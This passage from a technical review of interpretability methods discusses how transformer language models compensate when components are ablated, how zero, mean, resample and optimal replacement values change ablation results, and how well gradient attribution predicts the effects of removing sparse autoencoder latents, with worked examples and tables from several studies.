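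Partial erasure is also common in much larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what different layers add to the stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the outputs of neighboring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. Layers further apart were not opposed on average. Each layer's correction also grew roughly in proportion to the output of the layer before it.

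The model is intact in these runs, so some compensation may be a correction that stops when its target is removed. But the pattern doesn't occur in GPT-2, so it can't explain the compensation there. Two layers can also write in opposing directions without affecting the measured logit.

### Varying a signal instead of deleting it

Compensation that comes from existing opposition to a signal should change steadily as the signal weakens, whereas compensation from a backup that switches on should start only once enough of the signal is missing. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish the two because it tests only one strength. The experiments in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, published in October 2026, vary the strength.

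The paper tests four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts, and the paper measures the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one. It identifies a "core" of one neuron in Llama-3-8B, and two in each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, that accounts for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement cut the margin by 53 to 57 percent.

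The paper concludes that these one or two neurons carry more than half of the verdict. But the swap reverses their signal instead of just removing it. Swapping every activation in the model would reverse the whole margin, a change of 200 percent. Measured against that, their share is 26 to 28 percent, which is still remarkable for so few neurons.

To vary the signal, the paper sets a core neuron's activation to

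a(λ) = m + λ(a − m)

where a is the neuron's normal activation on the statement, m is the midpoint between that and its activation on the partner, and λ is the dose. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. A dose of 1 leaves the activation at 6. A dose of 0 sets it to 4, which carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading. A dose of −1 sets it to 2, the partner's value. Ordinary ablations also have a place on this scale: zeroing this neuron would be a dose of −2.

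The next step is to measure how a later component, r, affects the verdict at each dose. This takes one intervention inside another:

1. Run the model on the statement with the core at dose λ, and record the margin.
2. Run it on the partner statement with the core at the same dose, and record r's activation. At a dose of 0.5, the core neuron in the example has an activation of 5 on the statement and 3 on the partner.
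3. Run the original statement again with the core at dose λ, but give r the activation recorded in step 2.
4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 1. The result is E(λ).

E(λ) is the support that r gives to the right verdict when the core's signal has strength λ. If it is negative, r opposes the verdict. The paper fits this support with a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is r's support at dose 0. The core no longer distinguishes the two statements at that dose, so this support must come from information that reaches r by other routes. The slope γ is the change in r's support per unit of dose. A component with a positive slope reinforces the core's signal, and one with a negative slope opposes it. In the intact model the dose λ is 1, so r's support is own + γ.

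For one neuron in Mistral's last layer, own is −0.39 and γ is −0.40. Its support for the right verdict is therefore −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the core's signal is removed, and about zero when the signal is reversed. Removing the signal restores 0.40 logits through this neuron because the neuron then opposes the right verdict less, though it doesn't support that verdict at any of these doses.

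The paper reports tests of 81 components downstream of the core, mostly neurons and parts of attention heads. It counts 68 as following the law, of which 52 oppose the core and 16 reinforce it. A component is counted if its slope differs reliably from zero, even if a straight line fits poorly.

The paper also tested the shape of the response by using the lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 to predict the results at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model, and the typical error was 9 percent of a component's range. This is evidence against a sharp switch, but it doesn't establish that the response is a straight line, because the new doses lie between the fitted ones and almost any smooth curve would predict the results there well. Curves with a quadratic term fit these points better, with about a sixth of the weighted squared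 error.

Rescaling explains little of these responses. For three featured neurons, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the final normalization explains at most 4.5 percent of the change in support. All three neurons' responses changed from opposition to support at strong enough doses, and normalization can't cause that change because it multiplies everything by a positive factor. This result is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent, because replacing one natural activation with another changes the length of the residual stream very little, whereas deleting a component often shortens it.

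### Standing opposition or dormant backups

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* concludes that compensation comes from opposition already present in the intact model, which an ablation merely releases, and not from a reaction to damage. It treats the slope γ as a fixed property of the trained model. The featured neurons fit this description well, since they oppose the right verdict in intact runs. The late feed-forward layers in Chinchilla and many of the neurons that Rushing and Nanda found also fit it well.

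The paper also shows that the weights alone partly predict the size of γ. A later component's slope tends to be steeper when the direction it reads more closely matches the direction a core neuron writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This doesn't favor standing opposition over a dormant backup, because a backup that switches on when the core's signal disappears must also detect that signal through its weights, directly or indirectly.

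In GPT-2 small, the paper tested components that other researchers had already labeled. It treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and examined ten later heads from the known circuit, using 300 pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged. Seven heads followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. This strongly supports the release of opposition, at least for that head.

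Five of the other heads were documented backups, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The paper's interpretation is less convincing for these, because a head with a negative slope can still support the right answer. Suppose own is 0.3 and γ is −0.1. The head's support is 0.2 in the intact model and rises to 0.3 when the core's signal is gone. Since it helps in both cases, one could equally call it a backup that the core partly holds back. GPT-2 small's backups, as a group, contribute positively in the intact model. The equation describes how their support changes, but it is consistent with both interpretations.

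A component that follows the law can still look dormant. If own is 0.1 and γ is −0.1, its support in the intact model is zero, because what it learns by other routes exactly offsets its opposition to the core. A few components in Llama come close to this, although the values are only a few thousandths of a logit. Before calling a component dormant, a researcher would have to check whether its support is flat or changing just below the full dose.

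Three of the ten heads didn't follow the law. Two documented backups showed no measurable response to the core. The response of head 11.10, the other negative name mover, fell and then rose as the dose changed. The core affects 11.10 largely through head 10.7, and the response became nearly straight when the experiment controlled 10.7 along with the core. So a bend can come from an intermediate component that the experiment didn't control, and doesn't necessarily indicate a switch.

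How the paper chose components in the four larger models limits how far the result generalizes. The paper searched the weights for components that promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". In Qwen, this search found 6,310 candidates, but the paper tested only 22. The ratio of 52 opposing to 16 reinforcing components describes only this selection, as the paper acknowledges. The test would miss a backup that passes information to later layers without promoting any such word itself.

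The law also holds only over a limited range. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses flatten, and only 10 of the 68 components stay on their lines. Ordinary ablations often fall outside this range, as mean ablation of head 9.6 does on 40 percent of the sentence pairs. The law therefore can't fully account for the ablation results it was meant to explain. The paper also doesn't rule out components that don't respond to the core when it is at full strength and respond only after an ablation. In the three-component example, C is such a component because it writes nothing until A falls below 2.

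Rushing and Nanda discuss a third possibility, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer adjusts it to reduce the remaining error, so a head copies a name only if no earlier head has already done so. As evidence, they gave GPT-2 small's backups the version of the stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began copying names. The backups also sometimes copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. Copying names would then be part of the backups' normal function, and their response to an ablation could be gradual, as in the dose experiment. But the hypothesis doesn't fit every head. Induction heads, for instance, don't seem to have replacements, although Rushing and Nanda call that observation anecdotal.

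### Release and response in models of different sizes

In November 2026 Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured release and other responses in the same ablations. They used the task about Mary and John, and removed heads that copy the right name. They then divided the change in the margin exactly:

ablation effect = contribution removed − release − response − rescaling

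Release is the change in the contribution of copy-suppression heads when a component is removed. These heads, such as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict. Response is the change in the contributions of all other remaining heads and feed-forward layers. Rescaling is the change that the final normalization adds.

When the researchers removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, compensation totaled 0.97 logits. Release (less suppression) accounted for 0.32 of this, about a third, and response for 0.51. The response term includes backups, but also any component that opposes the answer less without meeting the definition of a copy-suppression head.

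The team then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They adjusted the ablation in each model to remove a contribution of roughly 0.8 logits, and measured the results on 2,000 new sentences.

| Model size | Contribution removed | Release | Response | Rescaling | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
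| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models recovered slightly more than they lost, while the three larger ones recovered between 32 and 46 percent of their loss. Neither explanation of compensation fits all six models. Release accounted for most of the compensation in the smallest model but almost none in the next two, where other components responded instead. Recovery seems to drop sharply between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters rather than decline steadily with size. With only one training run per size and a single task, this drop could be an accident of these particular models.

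The larger models have less suppression to release. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, the copy-suppression heads lower the margin by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models favor the right name too strongly in middle layers and correct this later. Measured after each layer, the margin shows such a peak in the four smaller models but not in the two largest. However, the peak disappears when the researchers compare the right name with the average of the rest of the vocabulary instead of with the other name.

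Compensation also occurs when heads are damaged but not removed. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of the copying heads to 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The margin fell by 55 percent of the lost contribution in the smallest Pythia model and by 91 percent in the largest. An ablation effect measured in a small model may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of similar damage in a larger one.

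To measure how much the responses matter, the researchers froze the responding heads at their intact outputs. In the 12-billion-parameter model, this lowered the margin by a further 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07. Other heads probably change in the harmful direction and offset the ones that help, so individual responses can be large even when the net response is small.

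The 1-billion-parameter model shows the reverse. A single head supplied at least 90 percent of the positive response from attention heads, but freezing it lowered the margin by only 0.10. When the team froze the copy-suppression heads too, the ablation effect rose to 0.82, about the size of the contribution removed. The copy-suppression heads apparently suppress less when the responding head is frozen, but not when it is free to respond. One form of compensation can therefore replace the other, so the split between reduced suppression and positive response in a single ablation doesn't show how much the model depends on either.

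To test what the two groups respond to, Gupta and colleagues hid the copying heads' output only from selected later heads, leaving it in place for every other component. The copy-suppression heads again subtracted less, so they respond to the copied name itself. The backup heads hardly changed, so they don't simply detect the missing signal in their own input. Their response to a full ablation must depend on changes elsewhere in the network. A backup's slope in a dose experiment may therefore reflect a chain of intermediate components, as it did for head 11.10, rather than direct opposition to the core.

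## One attention head, two replacement values, two answers

An ablation's result also depends on the value that replaces the component. In May 2026, a researcher working alone ablated the same attention head in Gemma-2-2B with two different replacement values, and the results supported opposite conclusions. The researcher had trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's internal vectors. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few latents from a large dictionary. One of this SAE's 16,384 latents seemed to detect the second occurrence of a word or phrase in a short stretch of text.

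To find the head behind this latent, the researcher generated 2,000 synthetic prompts. Each had a random beginning, two tokens A and B, a short gap, and A again. The table shows how much ablating each of four heads in layer 12 changed the latent's activation.

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation points to head 3 as the latent's main source. Under mean ablation, ablating head 3 slightly raises the latent's activation, and no head changes it by more than about 14 percent. This example covers only one latent in one layer, and the percentages come from a single run. The two methods sometimes agree. Ablating head 6 reduced the activation of another latent, active in repeated phrasing, by about 30 percent under both.

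The researcher blamed zero ablation, because heads don't output exactly zero in normal use. But the problem could instead be the average, which came from the same prompts. Those prompts all end in a repeat, so if head 3 writes a similar signal at every repeat, mean ablation may preserve some of that signal. Only one feed-forward layer and some normalization come between head 3 and the SAE, so a zero output could have disrupted few later components. Replacing the head's output with its average over prompts without repeats would help to distinguish the two explanations. If head 3 drives the latent, that replacement should lower the latent's activation too.

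### What each replacement keeps and removes

Zero ablation tests how the model would behave if the component output nothing, mean ablation if it output the same thing on every input, and resample ablation if it responded to some other input.

As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever is constant. The choice of reference inputs therefore partly determines what the ablation tests. A fourth method, counterfactual ablation, replaces the component's output with its value on a matched input that differs only in the relevant words, such as the same sentence with other names.

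| Replacement | Keeps | Removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | The average and the variation around it | The model may never have processed this value |
| Mean | Whatever is constant across the reference inputs | The variation | No single input may produce the average |
| Resample | Whatever is constant, and a realistic value | Information about the present input | The new value carries information about another input |
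| Counterfactual | Everything the two matched inputs share | Only what differs between them | Some relevant information may remain |

No ablation method is right for every purpose. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation partly because the versions of mean ablation it tried barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output, not as an exact measure of what the head does.

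### The three-component example again

In the earlier example, A writes 3, B writes 1, and C writes max(0, 2 − A), so the intact output is 4. Suppose A writes 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four reference inputs, an average of 2.5, while B always writes 1.

| Replacement for A | C | Output | Direct effect | Ablation effect | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean (2.5) | 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
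| Resample: 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample: 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Resample: 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample: 4 | 0 | 5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average over resamples | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Mean ablation has an effect of 0.5, the 3 − 2.5 that the additive model predicts. C does not compensate, because it switches on only when A falls below 2. A researcher who used only mean ablation would conclude that this model is additive and miss the backup.

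Resample ablation replaces A with 2.5 on average, the same value that mean ablation uses, but its average effect is only half as large because one of the four draws switches C on, and C's output compensates for part of the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats all three methods as points on one continuous scale of signal strength, and here C responds only at the low end of that scale.

### When a replacement misleads later layers

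Unlike Steerling-8B, an ordinary model has no value that means "component missing". Any replacement can therefore cause spoofing, in which later layers process the inserted value as if it were information about a different input.

Li and Janson illustrate the problem with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to distinguish them. Without that component's information, the best it can do is give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Resample ablation may insert the component's value from the other input. The classifier then gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. Keeping each component within its usual range doesn't prevent this kind of damage, because the inserted value is already within that range.

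A mean can also be an unusual value. If a neuron's activation is always either 0 or 10, its average may be 5, which never occurs. Li and Janson add that the activations in a layer are so closely related that nearly any ablation creates a combination that no real input produces. Such a combination is a problem only if it changes what later layers do for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

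Resampling can also put information about one word at the position of another if the two sentences have different structures. Li and Janson found relatively high resample losses on the task about Mary and John, where the sentences follow several templates, and relatively low losses on a task called Greater-Than, where every prompt has the same structure. In Greater-Than, the model completes the end year of a span, such as one that starts in 1812 and whose end year is given only as "18".

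The choice of replacement seems to matter more when researchers ablate most of a model at once, as they do when testing whether a small circuit is sufficient. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), zeroing 71 to 95 percent of the connections between components reduced accuracy to below 0.4 percent in models with at least 410 million parameters, while mean ablation left the circuits with 14 to 68 percent accuracy. The choice also changed the conclusion about whether circuits specialize. Circuits did slightly better on the range of inputs they came from, an advantage that was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation, not significant in any model under mean ablation, and absent under zero ablation. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled values rather than to real specialization.

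*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in circuits found and tested with values from altered prompts. With mean ablation instead, circuits for one task, involving docstrings, scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B.

Other results hardly depend on the replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ablated circuits for six tasks in five models and measured the loss of accuracy on each task. For circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, the losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. For circuits of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the method used to find them. This is good evidence that zero ablation can be adequate for comparing large groups of components, but weaker evidence about single heads, because errors that affect one head may average out over a group.

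The GPT-2 small experiments with backup heads show both patterns. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by their separate ablation effects, the AUC was 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resample ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation. Their ranking by growth hardly depended on the replacement, possibly because subtracting one ablation effect from another cancels some of the damage that the replacement value itself causes.

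### Choosing the least harmful constant

Li and Janson propose a method that they call optimal ablation. They ask how well the model could perform without any information from the component, and replace the component with the constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the intact model's output on input x, and M(x, a) is the output when the component's value is replaced with a. L is a loss that measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E is the average over inputs. For language models, L is usually the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Li and Janson find a* by starting from the component's mean value and adjusting it with gradient descent.

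The constant a* minimizes g(a), the average loss when the constant a replaces the head's output. Zero ablation has a loss of g(0), and mean ablation has a loss of g at the mean, so both losses are at least g(a*). Resample ablation draws its replacement value independently of the present input, so its loss is an average of g over many values. That average is also at least g(a*), because every value in it is. The argument doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends on the input.

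In the three-component example, the intact outputs on the four reference inputs are 3, 3, 4 and 5. If the loss is the squared difference between outputs, the best constant for A is 2.75, because it gives an output of 3.75, the average of those four. The average loss is then 0.6875, compared with 0.75 for mean ablation, 1.25 for zero ablation and 1.375 for resample ablation. Without C, the output would be linear in A, and the best constant would be the mean. For this reason, Li and Janson describe optimal ablation as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear models.

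Li and Janson applied optimal ablation to every head and feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small on the task about Mary and John. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11 percent of the loss from zero ablation, 18 percent of the loss from resample ablation and 33 percent of the loss from mean ablation. They attribute all the extra loss from the other methods to spoofing, because the optimal constant carries no more information about the input than the other replacements do. "Spoofing" is a broad term for the extra loss from zero ablation, which includes any loss caused by removing a constant output that later layers need.

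### Results on circuits and factual recall

Researchers can also test a circuit by keeping its connections intact and ablating all the others. On the same task, Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections, out of 32,491 in GPT-2 small. The loss with optimal ablation was 88 percent lower than with resample ablation, 62 percent lower than with mean ablation and 32 percent lower than with counterfactual ablation. The comparison with counterfactual ablation is the most informative, because given the bound, we already expect optimal ablation to have a lower loss than the other two.

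The circuit that researchers assembled by hand in 2022 also looked better under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had only 29 percent less loss than this one, while under the other methods, automated searches found smaller circuits with 84 to 85 percent less. Li and Janson count this in favor of optimal ablation because they see the manual circuit as reflecting a thorough understanding of the model. However, that circuit failed some of its own completeness tests, so it is an imperfect standard.

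Li and Janson tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL with prompts such as one asking which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The standard method, causal tracing, corrupts the subject's tokens with random noise, restores the intact output of some layers, and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. Noise leaves some information about the subject in place. Li and Janson instead replaced the subject's tokens with a learned constant, which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6 to 8.7 percent. Noise lowered it to 12.3 percent.

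The constant gave a more precise picture than noise of where the model recalls facts. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2 percent. For groups of layers centered on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0 percent with noise and 1.7 percent with the constant. Li and Janson trained a separate constant for each group of layers to maximize that group's recovery, which may explain part of the higher peak but can't explain the lower average for layers 15 to 23.

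### Later work on optimal constants

A later benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), was less favorable to the method. It used several replacement values to find circuits and scored how far each circuit's behavior was from the full model's, where 0 is best. On the task about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, circuits found with optimal constants scored 0.30, those found with means 0.29, and those found with counterfactual values 0.03. But the benchmark evaluated every circuit with counterfactual values, which favored circuits found the same way. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues also learned the constants before searching for a circuit, whereas Li and Janson learned both together. The result suggests that optimal constants offer little advantage when added to another search method, but it doesn't show how accurately they measure importance.

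Cost is another obstacle, since gradient descent has to find a new constant for every component or circuit. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids this by approximating the loss with a quadratic. If a unit has activation aₛ on example s, and the loss there has slope gₛ and curvature hₛ, the best constant is

c* = (Σ hₛaₛ − Σ gₛ) / Σ hₛ, summed over all examples s

The first term is an average weighted toward examples where the loss is sensitive to the unit. The second corrects for examples where the loss would fall if the activation changed slightly. In Li and Janson's setting, the slopes are zero because the loss is at its minimum when the component has its intact value. The paper uses the formula to decide which units to prune from a network. A quadratic is accurate only for small changes, so it could miss a backup that switches on far from the intact value.

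### What a good constant can hide

One objection to optimal ablation is that a constant chosen for its low loss may hide the model's dependence on a component. This happens when the component's output is constant. If a component writes 5 on every input, the optimal replacement is 5 and ablation adds no loss, even if the model would fail completely without the component. A narrow set of inputs creates the same problem. If the right answer were "Mary" in every sentence, a constant that promotes "Mary" could replace the name movers without increasing the loss.

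The constant might also activate a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use. Li and Janson acknowledge this but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, because dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. That argument is weak for GPT-2 small, whose backup heads contribute more once the name movers are removed.

Their experimental check is more convincing. They chose random circuits of 400 to 500 connections and trained constants for everything outside them. On the task about Mary and John, these circuits had an average loss of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for a circuit from their search, so good constants can't make arbitrary components perform the task. The check doesn't rule out that the search selected a real but normally unused pathway, along with constants that activate it.

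If training found a nearly optimal constant, a high loss under optimal ablation is therefore strong evidence that the model depends on the component, because no fixed value can replace the component's output. A low loss shows only that the model can do without the component's information about these inputs. Zero ablation can then reveal whether the model depends on the component's constant output, although setting the output to zero may itself cause some of the damage.

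### Reporting an ablation

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often don't state which replacement value, output measure, and reference inputs they chose. If the replacement is a mean, authors also need to say whether they averaged over all token positions or separately at each one. The number of components ablated together matters too, because sensitivity to the replacement seems to grow with that number.

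Token position is just as important for latents. A latent can be active at dozens or hundreds of positions in a set of texts, and researchers usually ablate it where it is strongest. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six SAEs that differed in only one training choice each. In Gemma-2-2B, any two SAEs had the same strongest position for only 13.9 percent of latents. Differences between SAEs in a latent's effect accounted for 7.6 percent of the variance when the positions were chosen separately for each SAE, but almost none when all six shared the same positions. None of the five published papers Noël audited reported the position.

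Noël also found that two choices can each reverse a comparison on identical data. One is whether to exclude special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text. The other is whether to divide the effect by the size of the change made to the internal vector. Authors should state both choices and repeat the main result with at least one other replacement value. In the Gemma experiment, repeating the test with a second value removed the evidence for a link between head 3 and the latent before the researcher had published it.

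## Gemma 2 and the word "Turkish": predicting what removing a latent will do

To find the latents behind a behavior, researchers often rank latents by how closely their activations track it across many prompts, then ablate or amplify the top ones. This method can pick the wrong latent. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. When Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, removed the top-ranked latent, the probability rose only to 0.353. When they removed the latent ranked 23rd, it rose to 0.403. The slope of the output in the intact model predicted both results closely.

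### The sum and its error term

An SAE rewrites the vector x at one point in the model as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε

where fᵢ is the activation of latent i (zero or positive) and vᵢ is its direction. The bias b is the same on every input. The error term ε is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The SAE in the "Turkish" example has 131,072 latents, of which about 32 are active at an average token.

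Researchers train an SAE after the model is finished, and the model doesn't use it in an ordinary run. As with Steerling's residual, ε is what remains after subtracting the other terms from x, so the sum is always exact. But here roughly twenty layers follow the sum, not just the unembedding as in Steerling. So fᵢvᵢ is the latent's exact contribution to x, but not its effect on any logit.

The error term can be large. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between the reconstruction and the original vector, with a normalized squared error of 0.21, for an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the models they studied.

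### Removing one latent

To ablate latent i, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the model as far as the SAE's layer and record x.
2. Use the SAE to compute fᵢ.
3. Subtract fᵢvᵢ from x, leaving the bias, the error term and every other latent as they were.
4. Run the remaining layers on the edited vector.

Guo and colleagues do this at every token position except the first.

Replacing x with the SAE's reconstruction minus the latent, then comparing the result with the intact model, measures the effect of losing the error term as well as the latent. Suppose a logit is 5.0 in the intact model, 4.2 when the full reconstruction replaces x, and 4.0 when the reconstruction also lacks the latent. The comparison shows a drop of 1.0, but 0.8 of that comes from losing the error term.

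There are two ways to avoid the problem. Guo and colleagues keep the error term in both runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out of both when measuring a single latent's effect, so it compares one reconstruction with another. The two methods can give different answers, because later layers may respond differently to a change in x than to the same change in its reconstruction. Keeping the error term measures the latent's effect in the model that people use.

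### The two "Turkish" latents

Guo and colleagues ranked latents with FDFI, a statistical method that estimates how much each latent's activation helps predict the log-probability of the right answer. FDFI selected 39 latents for a task on the languages of different countries. The table compares two of them on the prompt about Turkey. Changes are measured in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within the task.

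| | Latent 102779 | Latent 99439 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by association | 1 | 23 |
| Size of the edit to the vectors | 97.0 | 24.2 |
| Predicted change | 0.012 | 0.224 |
| Measured change | 0.015 | 0.201 |
| Probability of "Turkish" after removal | 0.353 | 0.403 |

Removing the top-ranked latent changed the model's internal vectors four times as much but changed the answer far less. Latent 99439 was suppressing "Turkish", so its ablation effect is negative.

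The example shows that this can happen, but it doesn't show how often. Guo and colleagues chose it after seeing their overall results. Their rule required the latents selected by slope to have a larger joint effect than those selected by FDFI, and only one combination of model and task qualified. Neither removal changed the model's most likely answer.

### Gradient attribution and its limits

The predictions in the table come from gradient attribution. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to x, the predicted change from removing latent i is

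−fᵢ(vᵢ · g), summed over the edited positions

Here vᵢ · g is the slope of the output along the latent's direction. The top-ranked latent has a large activation but a slope near zero. The SAE's threshold doesn't affect the slope, because the SAE only determines how much to subtract.

The prediction assumes that the slope stays the same as the latent's activation falls to zero. Suppose that, with everything else fixed, the output depends on a latent's activation f as 2f − f²/2. At f = 1 the slope is 1, so gradient attribution predicts that removal will lower the output by 1, but the output falls by 1.5. At f = 3 the slope is −1, so the method predicts a rise of 3, but the output again falls by 1.5.

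A correction for curvature fixes both cases. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the change in output as

change = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change to the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. In the example, H is −1. At f = 3, the second term is ½ × (−1) × 9 = −4.5, and adding it to the predicted rise of 3 gives the true change of −1.5. Zhang and Wang divide the size of this term by the size of the first-order prediction to get a reliability score, where higher means less reliable. It is 0.5 at f = 1 and 1.5 at f = 3. Around 1 or above, curvature can reverse the sign of the prediction.

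Most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network, not the component. Across three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction. The full correction takes about three times as much computation as the single backward pass used in gradient attribution. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. These tests covered components such as attention heads, not SAE latents.

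A single correction can still miss a backup component. In the three-component example, gradient attribution predicts that removing A has an effect of 3, but the true effect is 1. The curvature at A = 3 is zero, so the reliability score is zero, its best possible value, and the correction changes nothing. The five-step version gives 1.2 because it also measures the slope at points where C is active.

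Guo and colleagues tested how well the slope predicts the effect of steering, here adding or subtracting a multiple of a latent's direction at the last position of the prompt. For small steps, the prediction was almost exact. For steps as large as the latent's highest observed activation, the prediction still had the right sign for 95 to 98 percent of the latents chosen by FDFI, depending on the model. At five times that size, the prediction was off by more than half its own value for 65 to 74 percent of them.

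Removing many latents together can also make the prediction inaccurate. A first-order estimate for a set is the sum of the estimates for its members, so it leaves out all interactions between them. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, Guo and colleagues removed two different sets of ten latents. The summed predictions were increases of 0.18 and 0.32 standard deviations, but the measured changes were decreases of 0.14 and 0.07. The predictions for the two single latents on the same prompt were close to the measured values.

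### Predicting an ablation from an association

An association score ranks latents but doesn't predict how much the output will change. To get a comparable prediction, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear probe for each latent, a straight line relating the answer's log-probability to how far the vector at the last position points along the latent's direction. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length. The predicted change in log-probability is the line's slope times the change that an ablation makes along that direction at the last position.

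They then ablated one latent at a time and compared both predictions with the results.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe does worse than chance mainly because it often predicts no change, which counts as a wrong sign. Comparing the errors is fairer, and the gradient is clearly better by that measure too.

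Even so, the gradient predicts direction better than size. The correlation between its predictions and the measured changes averaged 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) found that gradient scores in Gemma-2-2B had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the effects of replacing a latent's value with one from another run, but only 0.36 with the effects of zero ablation and 0.19 with those of mean ablation. They couldn't distinguish the mean-ablation correlation from zero.

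### Three reasons for the disagreement

Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between the probe's prediction and the gradient's splits exactly into three terms.

One term, the Stein residual, arises because a line fitted across prompts can have a different slope from the model's output on each prompt. Suppose the output stays at about 0 on prompts where a latent's score is near 0, and at about 1 on prompts where the score is near 10. The fitted line has a slope of 0.1, but the local slope is zero on every prompt. If the latent causes the difference, the probe will correctly predict the effect of lowering its score from 10 to 0, while the gradient will predict no effect. When the two predictions differ, only comparing them with real ablations shows which is wrong.

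The omitted-variable term covers differences between what varies with the probe's score and what the ablation changes. Suppose two latents always have the same activation, but only the second affects the output. A line fitted to the first latent's activation has a slope of 1, but removing that latent doesn't change the output. Latents in an SAE often overlap like this.

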